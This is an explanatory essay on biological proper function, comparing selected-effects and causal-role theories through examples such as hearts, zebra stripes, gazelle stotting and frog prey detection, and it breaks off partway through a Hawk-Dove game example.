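# Proper function in biology and whose standard of evaluation defines it

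## What it means for a part to have a proper function

In biology, the proper function of a part of an organism is what that part is supposed to do, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. Lungs exchange gases with the air, and the stomach digests food. Behaviours can have proper functions too, as when bees huddle together to keep warm. Biologists and doctors constantly make claims about proper functions. In the early seventeenth century, William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries. Such claims belong to teleology, the study of ends and the means to them. They puzzle philosophers because they set a standard. A heart that stops pumping has failed in a way that a stone rolling downhill cannot, and it is not obvious what makes this a failure and not just a change.

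The heart is the standard example in this debate. Each beat pushes blood into the arteries and also makes a sound. Every healthy heart does both through the same contractions, and both can be useful, since a doctor with a stethoscope learns a good deal from the sound. Yet whether a heart is defective depends on how well it pumps, not on how much sound it makes, so a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it.

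Biologists often reply, when a philosopher asks them what functions are, that a trait's function is just what it does. Garson (2019), in *The Strangeness of Functions*, reports hearing this many times and gives two reasons why it cannot be right. Traits do plenty of things that are not their functions: noses hold up glasses, and zebra stripes entertain safari guests. And a trait can have a function that it is unable to perform. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose digests nothing, but digesting is still what it is for. (There is a looser sense of the word, as when someone calls climate change "a function of" deforestation. That sense means only "effect", and it leaves no room for accidents or failures.)

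### What philosophers ask of an account

Philosophers commonly want an account of function to do three things: help explain why a trait is there, distinguish functions from lucky accidents, and allow for malfunction, which is a part's failure to perform its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) calls these demands canonical in the current debate but adds that not everyone accepts them. Tugby, in *Teleology*, adds that a theory should roughly fit how people already use the word "function" and should say what in the world makes a true function claim true.

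Biologists can use a trait's function to explain why the trait exists. In "The function of zebra stripes", the biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues argued that stripes deter biting flies, including the tsetse flies that carry sleeping sickness. To support this, they collected historical data on where tsetse flies and various predators had lived. Garson points out that this laborious work makes sense only if they were asking why zebras came to have stripes. But a zebra must already have stripes before they can deter flies, so this effect seems to come too late to explain why the zebra has them. Defenders of the selected-effects account reply that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in earlier generations.

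Robert Cummins, the philosopher most closely associated with the rival causal-role account, drew the opposite conclusion. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes him calling what the heart does "causally irrelevant to its presence". For Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, so pumping helps to explain how the body delivers oxygen to its tissues but not why vertebrates have hearts. Caro's paper shows that some biologists use "function" to ask about origins. This does not refute Cummins, because a physiologist can still use the same word to ask how a valve works.

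Distinguishing a part's functions from its accidental benefits is harder than it looks. In *Accidental Functions*, Ehring (1986) observes that many accounts count an effect as a function of a structure if the structure produces it within some system and the effect causally contributes to G. The accounts disagree about whether G is survival, reproduction, or, more vaguely, some goal or good of the system. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe a man who goes out to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a headache and so escapes a bomb that destroys his office. His headache contributed to his survival, but nobody thinks that headaches have the function of saving people from bombs, so contributing to G is not enough to make an effect a function. Dong and Piccinini also require that traits of the same type make the contribution regularly and reliably. A selected-effects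 theorist would say instead that helping our ancestors escape bombs is not the reason people have headaches today.

The demand about malfunction makes function claims normative, meaning that they set a standard which their object can fail to meet. Most of these authors use the word in a weaker sense than readers might expect. Garson means only that malfunction is possible, and makes no claim about values or what ought to happen. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, likewise sees no normativity here beyond the fact that a part may fail to do what it has a disposition to do. Some followers of Aristotle go much further and tie a thing's natural end to its good. Tugby sets aside the question of whether the two are linked, on the ground that it depends on hard problems in the theory of value.

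Several authors deny that a theory of function must account for malfunction. If a heart cannot circulate enough blood to keep its owner alive because it has a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, then on Cummins's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the heart simply lacks the function of circulating blood at that level. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters likewise deny that malfunction is important when biologists attribute functions. Wouters wants to free the study of biological function "from the yoke of the philosophy of mind", where some theories of thought and language do need a notion of malfunction. By contrast, Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that some devices cannot perform their own proper functions. Conley's *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023) argues that even a causal-role theorist can accommodate dysfunction.

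If no part can fail at its function, then functions set no standard, and there is no source of that standard to identify. A surgeon repairs the hole in the septum because something is wrong with that heart. Because Cummins rejects malfunction, he has to explain what is wrong without appealing to the heart's function, perhaps by appealing to the patient's wish to go on living.

### Function, goal, purpose and benefit

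Four words sit close together in this subject, and arguments go astray when a writer slides from one to another.

A function belongs to a part or behaviour within something larger. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat, for example, has the function of gauging temperature. A goal belongs to a whole system that tends to reach or keep some outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbance. A mammal's body, for instance, keeps its temperature nearly constant through a cold night and a hot afternoon. The purpose of a designed thing is what its maker has in mind. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer put them there to remove water. A benefit is any good effect, whatever the reason for it, such as the nose's support for a pair of glasses.

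A part's function can differ from what the whole system does, from a designer's purpose, and from any general benefit. The whole heating system keeps a room warm, not the metal strip in its thermostat. A wiper that has never cleared a windscreen because its designer got the angle wrong still has a purpose but benefits no one. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness is covered in millions of proteins and keeps changing their make-up, so by the time the host's immune system has learned to recognise one coat, the parasite has another. Garson describes the function of these proteins as helping the parasite evade detection. They have this function even though no designer intended it and it leaves the host worse off.

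Some philosophers define functions in terms of goals. On a theory that Tugby favours, something performs a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of the system. The two terms still differ in meaning, because the function belongs to the part and the goal to the whole system. A system can also have a goal without having a mind. Tugby is willing to call thermostats and house plants goal-directed, and does not think scientists who speak this way are describing purposeful agents.

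### Four questions inside "whose standard?"

Weber offers a way of writing out a function claim that shows how much the everyday version leaves unsaid. In full, he argues, such a claim relates at least four things:

F(X, G, S, φ), which reads: relative to the goal state G, the function of X within S is to do φ.

Here X is the part, φ is some activity of the part, and S is the system that contains it. G, the goal state, is the outcome relative to which someone ascribes the function. G need not be static or something the system strives for. For example, X can be the heart and φ pumping blood. If S is the cardiovascular system, G can be the circulation of the blood. If S is the whole mammal, G can be survival, or fitness, which is roughly an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. Weber holds that a claim with no goal state, stated or understood, is neither true nor false, just as "the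 function of X is to regulate blood glucose" is neither until someone says what X is. Once all four are specified, the claim is true if the system's having G depends on the part's activity, together with whatever other parts contribute.

With the claim laid out like this, "whose standard?" turns out to contain several questions:

1. Who chooses the goal state under discussion?
2. What makes the function claim true?
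3. Who or what benefits when the part performs its function?
4. Who, if anyone, evaluates the performance?

A cardiologist examining a woman with a weak heart might choose adequate circulation as the goal state, while an evolutionary biologist interested in the same organ might choose fitness. But the woman's circulation depends on her heart's pumping whatever anyone thinks or wants. Weber's main point is that our interests determine which truths about functions are worth knowing, not which claims are true. The philosopher John Searle disagrees. He holds that pumping is the heart's function only because we value life and survival, and that if we valued thumping noises above all, as a way to glorify God, thumping would be the function.

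Weber's analysis partly answers Searle's example. Searle has changed the goal state, but each claim completed with a goal state is still true or false on its own. Weber accepts that this allows as many true function claims as there are goal states. Relative to the chest's capacity to give off an audible beat, for example, the heart's function is to thump. His analysis therefore keeps every completed claim objective, but it doesn't yet explain why pumping, rather than thumping, should count as the heart's proper function.

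The woman benefits from her heart's pumping, and so does the heart itself, since its cells live on the oxygen that the blood brings them. The beneficiary can be separate from whatever makes it true that the heart's function is to pump blood. On a selected-effects reading, this is true of her heart because pumping helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, and they gain nothing from her heart now.

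A cardiologist evaluates a heart by listening to it and measuring its output, but a deer's heart can fail without a cardiologist to evaluate it. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, looks for an evaluator inside the animal, though he concedes that no single system in a mammal's body measures the heart's overall performance. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, helps to regulate heart rate but cannot detect congestive heart failure or cardiac arrest. Winning suggests that the evaluation happens at a much smaller scale. Cells contain proteins that respond to faults in other components by triggering repair or, in bad cases, the death of the cell, and he argues that thousands of such responses add up to a standard for the whole organ. He has detailed evidence for the cellular mechanisms, but he extends the account to the heart by analogy and says that nobody can yet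 trace the process there.

The dispute about the source of the standard is mainly about what makes a function claim true, and there are three main candidates. The first is the history of selection. On this view, the standard is whatever effect led natural selection to favour the trait in earlier generations, and no one need ever have chosen or applied it. The second is the observer. Searle holds, as Immanuel Kant did in his own way, that the standard comes from the people who describe the organism, so function claims are observer-relative, true only because of those people's values, interests or attitudes. The third is the organism itself, where the standard lies in what the living system needs to keep going or, according to Winning, in the checks that its own components carry out.

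All three standards give the same result for an ordinary heart, so the heart illustrates the problem but doesn't help solve it. Their results differ in more unusual cases. Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest an unfamiliar sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium survive from the start, but selection has not yet had time to favour it, so by the historical standard the new trait has no function.

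## Functions as effects that natural selection favoured

The historical standard ties a trait's function to the reason the trait is there. The philosopher Larry Wright put this link between functions and origins at the centre of the debate in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his analysis, "the function of X is Z" means two things:

(a) X is there because it does Z.

(b) Z is a result of X's being there.

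Vertebrates have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the heart's being there, so pumping is the heart's function. Thumping also results from the heart's being there, but nobody has a heart because hearts thump, so thumping fails clause (a). The two clauses also fit a windscreen wiper, which is on the car because it removes water. Wright wanted a formula that covered both organs and artefacts, and his is much shorter than the ones earlier philosophers had used.

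The formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. In one of Christopher Boorse's counterexamples, from 1976, a rubber hose carrying chlorine gas to a piece of laboratory equipment breaks, and the gas knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. Gas escapes as a result of the break, which satisfies clause (b). The break is still there because the escaping gas prevented the repair, which satisfies clause (a), so the formula wrongly makes releasing gas the function of the break.

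A selected-effects theorist blocks the example by restricting what "because" means in clause (a). Some earlier items of the same kind must have done Z while others did not, and those that did Z must have left more copies because they did it. The break in the hose persists because of what it does, but it had no predecessors or competing variants, so it is not there through selection.

Wright himself discussed natural selection but never equated functions with selected effects, as Garson (2020) points out in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan did so independently, in 1983 and 1984. Garson also found a forerunner in Goblot, a French philosopher who noticed around 1900 that red blood cells bind both oxygen and carbon monoxide, though physiologists call only the first a function. Goblot explained the difference by saying that a trait's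 function is the advantage for which selection preserved it. He also counted an engineer's choice among imagined designs as "selection". Garson rejects this because he thinks "selection for an advantage" means human choice in one case and natural selection in the other, and no single process covers both.

### Millikan's and Neander's definitions

Millikan's full definition takes up two chapters of her 1984 book. *In Defense of Proper Functions* has a rough version, in which an item has F as a proper function if it meets three conditions:

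1. The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy.
2. Those earlier items did F, partly because of properties that the copying preserved.
3. The item exists now because the earlier ones did F.

The woman with the weak heart shows how the conditions work. Parents pass on genes that guide the growth of a heart built much like their own, so hearts are copied only indirectly. Her ancestors' hearts pumped blood because they had the muscle and valves that such genes produce. This kept her ancestors alive long enough to have children, so the genes spread and she has a heart. Their hearts also thumped at every beat, but the thumping did nothing to spread the genes.

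By the third condition, she has a heart because those earlier hearts pumped, not because her own does. Millikan's "because" is therefore the ordinary causal one, in which the past explains the present. Wright had denied that his "because" reduces to a claim about what things like X did in the past, and Millikan complains that he never explained how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present.

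In a later paper, Garson holds that a selected-effects claim partly explains why a trait occurs in a population at all. It need not explain why every member has the trait, because selection sometimes keeps a trait rare, for example when the trait's advantage shrinks as it spreads.

By this definition, an item without ancestors has no function, however well made it is. Millikan therefore adds derived proper functions. An item has F as a derived function if the device that produced it has the function of doing F and normally does F by producing items like this one. Suppose a cuttlefish settles on a kind of gravel that no cuttlefish has met before, and its skin takes on a pattern that copies no earlier one. The mechanism that controls the skin has a long history of hiding cuttlefish by producing patterns, so this pattern has the derived function of hiding this cuttlefish. If poor light leads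 the mechanism to produce the wrong pattern, that pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, even though the animal stands out against the gravel.

Millikan uses derived functions to extend the same definition beyond organs and instincts to learned behaviour, customs, words and tools. She argues that a device built on an entirely new principle can be a can opener even if it has never opened a can.

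*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines the proper function of a part as doing whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. (Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction together with its effects on the reproduction of its relatives.) This definition is closer to biology than Millikan's because it refers to genotypes, natural selection and the fitness of whole organisms, whereas hers requires only copying and a causal history. The two definitions give the same result for hearts, but they can give different results for a gene that spreads at its carrier's expense.

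### How recent the selection must be

Neither definition, as stated so far, limits how long ago the selection may have happened. Ostriches descend from birds whose wings natural selection favoured because they kept the birds in the air. If any past selection is enough to give a trait its function, ostrich wings still have the function of flying, and every living ostrich has defective wings. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) make this objection about ostrich wings and the eyes of certain cavefish in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*.

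Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the standard amendment to this account in 1994. He identifies a trait's functions with the effects that explain why natural selection has *recently* maintained it. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then kept bodies warm, and later made flight possible. On the amended account, a feather's function at any time is whatever effect has recently kept feathers in the population. So a part can lose one function and gain another while its structure stays much the same.

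Paul Griffiths defines the recent period as one long enough that the trait would have started to regress had it contributed nothing to fitness. Its length depends on the population, not on the person studying it. If observers could choose the period, a trait's function would again depend on them. Critics such as Wouters and Davies still find the account too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. It is vague on this point, but some vagueness is to be expected when the change itself is gradual. A lineage of birds that is losing flight will probably pass through generations in which there is no definite answer to whether the wings still have the function of flight.

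### From copying to persistence

A second amendment concerns what counts as selection. A developing brain grows far more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it keeps. Synapses that fire in step tend to survive, and the others disappear. This looks much like natural selection, except that synapses have no offspring and so don't meet Millikan's first condition.

Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. He defines a trait's function as an activity that caused either its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some items outlast others. He argues that philosophers accept the selected-effects account because it meets the three usual requirements for a theory of function, and that an account based on retention meets them equally well. He therefore sees no principled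 reason to insist on copying. Every function on the older account remains a function on his.

The amendment matters most for functions that arise within a single lifetime. After an injury, a brain region that used to process signals from one sense can come to serve another. No ancestor's brain need ever have done the same, but if the synapses in the region survived because of the new work they were doing, then on Garson's account that work is now their function. Learning by trial and error is similar. An animal tries several movements, one of them brings food, and it repeats that one. Millikan treats each repetition as a copy of the last. Garson suspects that what really happens is that one disposition in the brain outlasts its competitors. (The choice between these descriptions also bears on whether training can give functions to the parts of a machine.)

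The obvious worry is that many things persist without having functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a rock which wears away has malfunctioned. Garson's phrase "within a population" is meant to exclude such cases. The cases do seem relevantly different, since synapses compete and one may survive at another's expense, while a hard rock does nothing to its soft neighbour. The same restriction excludes Boorse's broken hose, where a single break persists and competes with nothing. But the theory now depends heavily on what a population is, and Garson has since conceded that his earlier statement of it created new puzzles.

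### What Harvey knew

William Harvey described the function of the heart about two centuries before Darwin. If "function" means "effect favoured by natural selection", it seems Harvey could not have understood his own claim. Wright, Boorse and several others have used this argument against selected-effects accounts. Millikan and Neander reject it, for incompatible reasons.

Millikan offers a theoretical definition of "function", like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and denies that she is describing what anyone means by the word. People recognised and drank water for thousands of years without knowing its composition. In the same way, Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what functions are. Millikan thinks little of the alternative, which is to look for the conditions that competent speakers have in mind when they use a word, and compares it to squaring the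 circle.

Neander thinks this gives up too much. In her view, philosophers of science do need conceptual analysis, but they should analyse how present-day biologists understand "proper function". She holds that these biologists implicitly take it to refer to the effects for which selection favoured a trait. Harvey's concept may have differed from theirs, just as a seventeenth-century chemist's concept of an element differed from ours.

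Her reply therefore depends on what biologists mean by "function", which is disputed. Garson notes that many philosophers reject the selected-effects account because evolutionary biologists do not generally mention selection history when they assign functions. He sides with Millikan, whose reply has its own weakness, since a theoretical definition is only as good as the theory that needs it. If selected effects turned out not to explain much, the fact that they can be discovered, as H2O was, would not justify the definition.

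García-Valdecasas and Deacon put the objection slightly differently. They argue that even if Harvey was right, the account implies that he was merely lucky, because he looked at what hearts currently do and this happened to match what selection had favoured. Millikan's good answer is that, in our world, complicated parts that serve an organism well always have the required history of selection. If so, Harvey was relying on an excellent sign of the heart's function, though he did not know why it was reliable, and he was no more lucky than a cook who judges that a liquid is acidic because litmus paper turns red.

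### The duplicate with no past

That answer depends on present performance and past selection going together, but one can imagine the first without the second. Millikan herself imagines scattered molecules converging by accident into an exact double of you, sitting beside you as you read. Its heart pumps as yours does, and it scratches when it itches. But the double is not a copy of you in the relevant sense, because nothing about you caused it to be as it is. By Millikan's definition, its heart does not have the function of pumping, and its eyes do not have the function of helping it find its way around.

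Most people find it hard to accept that the double's heart has no function. On any account that defines function only by what a thing can currently do, the double's heart has the same functions as yours, and many philosophers think a decent theory should have this result. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which has fooled people who knew perfectly well how to use the word "gold". The double shows all the usual marks of purpose without having any, just as litmus paper might turn red in some strange circumstance where there is no acid. She adds that imaginary counterexamples are the wrong way to test a theoretical definition. Chemists do not worry that one can conceive of worlds where water is not H2O.

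This position is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose the double's heart stops an hour after it appears. A doctor would treat the double like any other patient, and would surely say that something had gone wrong with its heart. Millikan can agree that the double is dying and that this is bad for it, but she can't say that its heart has failed to do what it was supposed to do, because in her view the double "falls under no norms". She has to distinguish harm from malfunction and say that the double has suffered only harm.

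The mutant bacterium is a more serious problem than the double because it could easily exist, since mutations sometimes help the first organism that carries them. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find it absurd that such a trait would become functional only in the next generation. Goblot said that a new variation that happens to help its bearer is useful but not yet *made for* that use. It acquires an end, in his sense, once selection has established it because it was useful. A selected-effects theorist can likewise say that the bacterium digests the new sugar and benefits from doing so, without using the word "function". That is enough for someone asking why bacteria of this kind have the trait, because the benefit does not yet explain why they have it. But a microbiologist who wants to know how this bacterium stays alive has no reason to treat the new enzyme differently from the old ones.

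### Does selection presuppose function?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the trouble with new traits comes from a deeper problem. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that lets some organisms through to the next generation and blocks others, but does no physical work. Organisms do all the work of staying alive, growing and producing offspring before the filter has anything to act on. For selection to favour stripes because they deter flies, the stripes must already have been deterring flies. So traits function first and selection preserves the ones that function well. They say that defining functions by selection reverses this order, and that trying to trace a function to its source this way leads to a vicious regress.

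The objection is right that the first zebras' stripes deterred flies before selection favoured them. But Millikan's definition requires only that the ancestors' traits *did* F, not that F was already their function. Selection then favoured stripes because they deterred flies, so later stripes have deterring flies as their function. The definition is therefore not circular, and the regress stops at the first stripes, which deterred flies without having any function.

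García-Valdecasas and Deacon would not be satisfied, because they think the first stripes' effect was already a function. They define function by the work an organism does in the present to counter its parts' tendency towards disorder. They say a successful theory must account for both benefit to the organism and the physical work that keeps it going. The selected-effects account explains neither, but failing to meet these additional demands doesn't make a definition circular. The dispute is over whether "function" should refer to the useful effects that selection starts from or the ones it has preserved.

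The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that selected-effects theorists disagree about whether selection is only a filter. Neander gives selection a creative role, while Elliott Sober treats it as a filter on variation that arises independently. The case for a creative role is strongest for complex organs such as the eye, which depend on a long series of steps. A filter acting once can only keep or discard what it receives. Over many generations, however, selection changes which genes are common, and so which further combinations are likely to arise. Selection therefore helps to explain why there are eyes to preserve, although this doesn't make it a form of work in the physical sense.

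### The gene's advantage and the organism's

In the later paper, Garson compares functions with mass and gravity, which don't depend on what anyone values or thinks. He allows that minds sometimes do the selecting, as when females of some species prefer certain males. But that past selection would still be a fact if nobody today cared about it, so function claims based on it are observer-independent.

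The standard need not belong to the organism, though assuming that it does leads to no error in the case of the heart. A gene that helps to build a heart can reach the next generation only if the body around it lives and reproduces, so what helps the gene spread usually helps the animal too. Some genes, however, can spread without helping the animal. Normally, when a male carries two different versions of a gene, half of his sperm carry each. A segregation distorter is a gene that spoils the sperm carrying the other version. In the best-known example, in fruit flies, a male with one copy of the distorter passes it on to nearly all of his offspring instead of about half.

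The distorter spreads because it spoils rival sperm. It is a copy of earlier distorters that did the same, and it exists because they did. By Millikan's three conditions, spoiling rival sperm is therefore its proper function. The fly gains nothing from this, loses a large share of its sperm, and may well be less fertile as a result. A distorter that stopped spoiling sperm would be failing by the historical standard, even though it would no longer be harming the fly.

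In *A Plea for the Plurality of Function*, Cheng (2016) reports two responses that Godfrey-Smith considered. The first is to accept that functions are whatever powers selection has favoured, even if some of them serve genes at the expense of organisms. Godfrey-Smith called this the "more heartless approach" and did not endorse it. Garson seems comfortable with something like it, since he suspects that selfish DNA, which copies itself around the genome, also undergoes the right kind of selection. The second response, which resembles a view of Robert Brandon's, is to add the condition that a trait has a function only if it makes its possessors better adapted than their rivals. Neander's wording suggests a similar restriction, because she requires a contribution to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and a distorter that only reduces a male's fertility makes none.

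The heartless approach keeps the account simple and the source of the standard purely historical, but it leaves proper functions with no fixed connection to the good of the organism. Adding Brandon's condition restores the connection and excludes the distorter. Since selection did favour the distorter, the history of selection cannot exclude it, and the organism's fitness is serving as a second requirement. Anyone who imposes that requirement needs a reason for judging function by what benefits the fly rather than the gene. Fitness also differs from welfare, since a trait that shortens an animal's life can increase its fitness if the animal leaves more offspring before it dies.

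### Whether history makes a difference now

García-Valdecasas and Deacon report another objection, raised by Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard. If the selected-effects account is right, a trait's function bears no relation to what the trait currently contributes to the organism. Functions would then be epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects of their own. The imaginary double's heart pumps exactly as yours does, though only yours has the function of pumping, so having the function cannot be what makes a heart pump.

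The last point is true, and selected-effects theorists can accept it without giving up their theory. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock. A rock is igneous because it formed from molten material, and a perfect replica made in some other way would be just as hard and heavy. The rock's origin still had effects, since it explains why the rock has the crystals it has. Likewise, the heart in the woman's chest is one result of the pumping of ancestral hearts, so that history helps explain why she has a heart.

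Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, grants that selected functions lack the relevant causal power, but argues that they still have a significant role when physiologists and neurophysiologists explain how complex systems operate. A textbook chapter on the heart describes how hearts in general work when each valve and chamber does its job. A medical student needs to know those jobs before the chapter can help her understand a patient whose valve leaks. Physiologists therefore have a use for the idea of normal function, but this leaves open whether selection has to be what defines "normal".

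Christensen and Bickhard are right that selection history does nothing to keep a heart beating, but that doesn't mean history can't set the standard for a heart. A misprint is an error because it differs from what the author wrote, even though the manuscript exerts no force on the printed page. Their objection has more weight for someone who thinks that a standard for a living thing must be connected to whether it stays alive. The selected-effects account doesn't require this connection. In the fruit fly with the distorter, one gene is doing exactly what selection favoured, and the fly would be better off if the gene stopped.

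## How a function is assigned to a behaviour

On the selected-effects account, what a behaviour is for depends on past selection, but field biologists can only watch what animals do now. Stotting shows how much they can learn this way. When a predator approaches, Thomson's gazelles often leap with all four legs held stiff, both before and during their escape. This is puzzling because the leaps make a gazelle easy to see and presumably slow it down.

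Tim Caro, who later worked on zebra stripes, published a study of stotting in 1986. Biologists had by then proposed at least 11 explanations, according to Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts* (1986), and Caro had seen Thomson's gazelles stot on more than 200 occasions, usually in response to a cheetah. Six of the explanations can be told apart, at least in principle, by what an observer should expect to see:

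| Supposed function of stotting | What to expect if this is right |
|---|---|
| To warn other gazelles | A gazelle with no others nearby does not stot |
| To keep the herd together | Other gazelles gather round or follow the one that stots |
| To confuse the predator | Only gazelles in groups benefit, and they benefit more when more of them stot |
| To startle the predator | Gazelles stot when the predator is close, and it hesitates |
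| To signal to the predator that the gazelle has seen it | Predators that rely on surprise give up the hunt |
| To advertise strength and health | Healthier gazelles stot more, and predators chase those that stot less |

Some observations would count against several explanations of stotting. A gazelle that stots when it is alone, for example, has no other gazelles to warn and no group to get lost in. Other observations fit more than one explanation. A cheetah that gives up when a gazelle stots may have done so because it lost the advantage of surprise, or because it judged the gazelle too fast to catch. A sighting helps to decide between two explanations only where they lead to different expectations, so 200 sightings may be less informative than a reader would assume.

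Caro concluded that stotting informs a predator that the gazelle has detected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling this hypothesis "the strongest candidate" for the function of stotting. He thought there was too little evidence to support or refute the rival hypotheses that stotting startles predators, advertises health, keeps the herd together or raises the alarm.

Two years later, Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe reported on gazelles hunted by African wild dogs. *Antelope pronking* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) says the dogs were less likely to make a kill when more of the gazelles they were chasing stotted, and that individual gazelles that stotted for more of the chase were less likely to die. The first result fits the confusion hypothesis, and the second fits the idea that stotting is an honest signal of good condition. But the data were scanty, and the results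 were barely statistically significant.

The two studies need not conflict. Cheetahs stalk their prey and depend on surprise, so a gazelle gains by showing a cheetah that it has been seen. Wild dogs run their prey down, so a gazelle gains more by showing them that it will be hard to catch. The same leap could send both signals, and on the selected-effects account a behaviour can have two functions if selection favoured it for two effects.

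### From present use to past selection

A correlation between stotting and survival is not enough to show even that stotting is currently useful. Healthy gazelles may both stot more and run faster, in which case those that stot more would survive more often even if predators ignored it. To show that stotting itself helps, a biologist needs evidence that predators respond to it, for instance by switching to a gazelle that stots less.

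Good evidence of this kind would show that stotting contributes to a gazelle's survival today, which is all a causal-role theorist needs. A selected-effects theorist also has to show that earlier gazelles varied in how readily they stotted, that their offspring inherited the difference, and that those which stotted left more offspring because predators responded. Nobody can observe this directly. The best indirect argument is that stotting appears to have drawbacks for the gazelle, so it would probably have declined if it had brought no benefit in the recent past. This makes it likely that selection has maintained stotting for some effect, but it doesn't show which one, or why the first gazelles to stot did so.

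Comparing species can supply some of the missing history. In *Adaptive significance of antipredator behaviour in artiodactyls*, Caro tested explanations for 17 antipredator behaviours against data on 200 species of deer, antelope and other even-toed hoofed mammals. For example, a behaviour that signals to stalking predators should be more common in species that those predators hunt. Such a pattern across many species is hard to attribute to the peculiarities of one herd, though related species may also behave alike because they inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor.

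In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff write that explicit statements of the form "the function of X is Y" are fairly rare in papers that report data. The title of one paper on ants is a question about the function of their encounter patterns, but the paper never states an answer in that form. Implicit claims are much more common. For example, one researcher studied brown hares, which stand up on their hind legs when a fox approaches, and compared the idea that this helps them watch the fox with the idea that it deters pursuit. The researcher concluded that the hares are signalling to the fox that it has been detected, much as Caro had concluded about gazelles.

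### Feathers and exaptation

A trait's present use and the use it was selected for differ most when its use has changed, as may have happened with feathers during the evolution of flight. Some dinosaurs had feathers, but according to a 2011 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, more information is needed to determine whether early feathers served for display or for warmth. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that we generally can't find out what selection was acting on in extinct animals, so palaeontologists have to ask what a fossil structure could have contributed to the animal's capacities.

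Biologists once used the word "pre-adaptation" for a trait that selection had favoured for one use and that later proved useful for another. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba thought this word suggested that the trait had evolved in preparation for its later role, and in 1982 they proposed "exaptation" instead. An exaptation is a trait that selection originally favoured for another use, or that arose as a by-product, and that an organism has since co-opted for its current use.

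On Godfrey-Smith's amended account, an exaptation gains its new function once selection maintains it for the new use, even if its form stays the same. Allen and Bekoff use the word "design" for structures that selection has also modified to do the job better. By this standard, dogs' paws have the function of scratching fleas but are not designed for it unless selection has modified them for scratching. Flight feathers, which differ in form from down, are a much better candidate for design. A study like Caro's could show that stotting is useful without showing that selection has shaped the stiff-legged leap itself for signalling.

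### Flies, food or small dark things

Even when we know enough about what an animal's ancestors did, we sometimes can't agree on how to describe it. A frog will snap at almost any small dark moving thing, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Where frogs evolved, such things were mostly insects. When an ancestral frog snapped successfully, it caught a fly, food, and a small dark moving thing at once, so it is unclear which of these the snap is supposed to catch.

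"Flies" is the easiest description of the frog's target to reject. A frog that swallowed a small beetle would have benefited in the same way, so selection did not depend on the prey being a fly. The choice between "food" and "small dark things" is much harder. Only food benefited the frog's ancestors, but they would not have snapped at an edible grub lying motionless in front of them.

Millikan and Neander are mainly interested in what the signal in the frog's brain represents, but both base their answers on function. Millikan chooses food because she looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal, such as the tongue and stomach, and asks what had to be true for their response to help the frog's ancestors. The thing they responded to had to be nourishing, since a small, dark speck of grit would not have helped a hungry frog. On her view, then, a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed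 to do what the snap is for, even though every part of its body is working.

Traits often fail in this way without being damaged. Millikan calls the conditions in which a trait performed its function in the past "Normal", with a capital N, though they need not be common. Most sperm never fertilise an egg because they never meet one, and nothing is wrong with them. A frog snapping at a pellet is also outside the conditions in which snapping fed its ancestors.

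Neander takes the function of a frog's prey-detecting cells, at least, to be detecting small dark moving things. The cells contribute to feeding by responding to objects of a certain size and movement, while the tongue and stomach catch and digest the prey. A neurophysiologist who wants to explain how a normal frog catches prey has to describe this response. If the cells' function were to detect food as such, they would fail whenever they responded to a passing pellet, even though a healthy frog's cells respond the same way. Neander wants to reserve the idea of malfunction for cases such as an injured frog whose cells no longer respond to small dark things at all.

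Both answers can be right about function, because they are about different parts. The cells detect small dark moving things and thereby help the snap to bring in food, just as the heart pumps and thereby helps to deliver oxygen. The conflict remains for anyone who needs a single answer to what the brain signal represents, since the signal is both the output of the detecting cells and the input to the snap. Past selection involved the whole sequence, from the moving speck to the fed frog. It rules out flies as an answer, but it doesn't determine which step in the sequence to use when we decide whether the signal was mistaken.

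### When success depends on what others do

Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, deny that a trait's selected effect generally explains why an animal has it. One of their examples is stotting, a signal gazelles give to cheetahs. Stotting can help stop a hunt only if cheetahs heed it, and cheetahs gain by heeding it only if the gazelles that stot have usually seen them. Whether either behaviour is beneficial therefore depends on how common the other is.

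A trait's success can also depend on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The textbook model is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two types of animal within one species, "hawks" and "doves", meet in random pairs and compete for a prize. Suppose the prize adds 4 units of fitness and injuries from losing a fight subtract 10.

- Two doves share the prize, so each gets 2.
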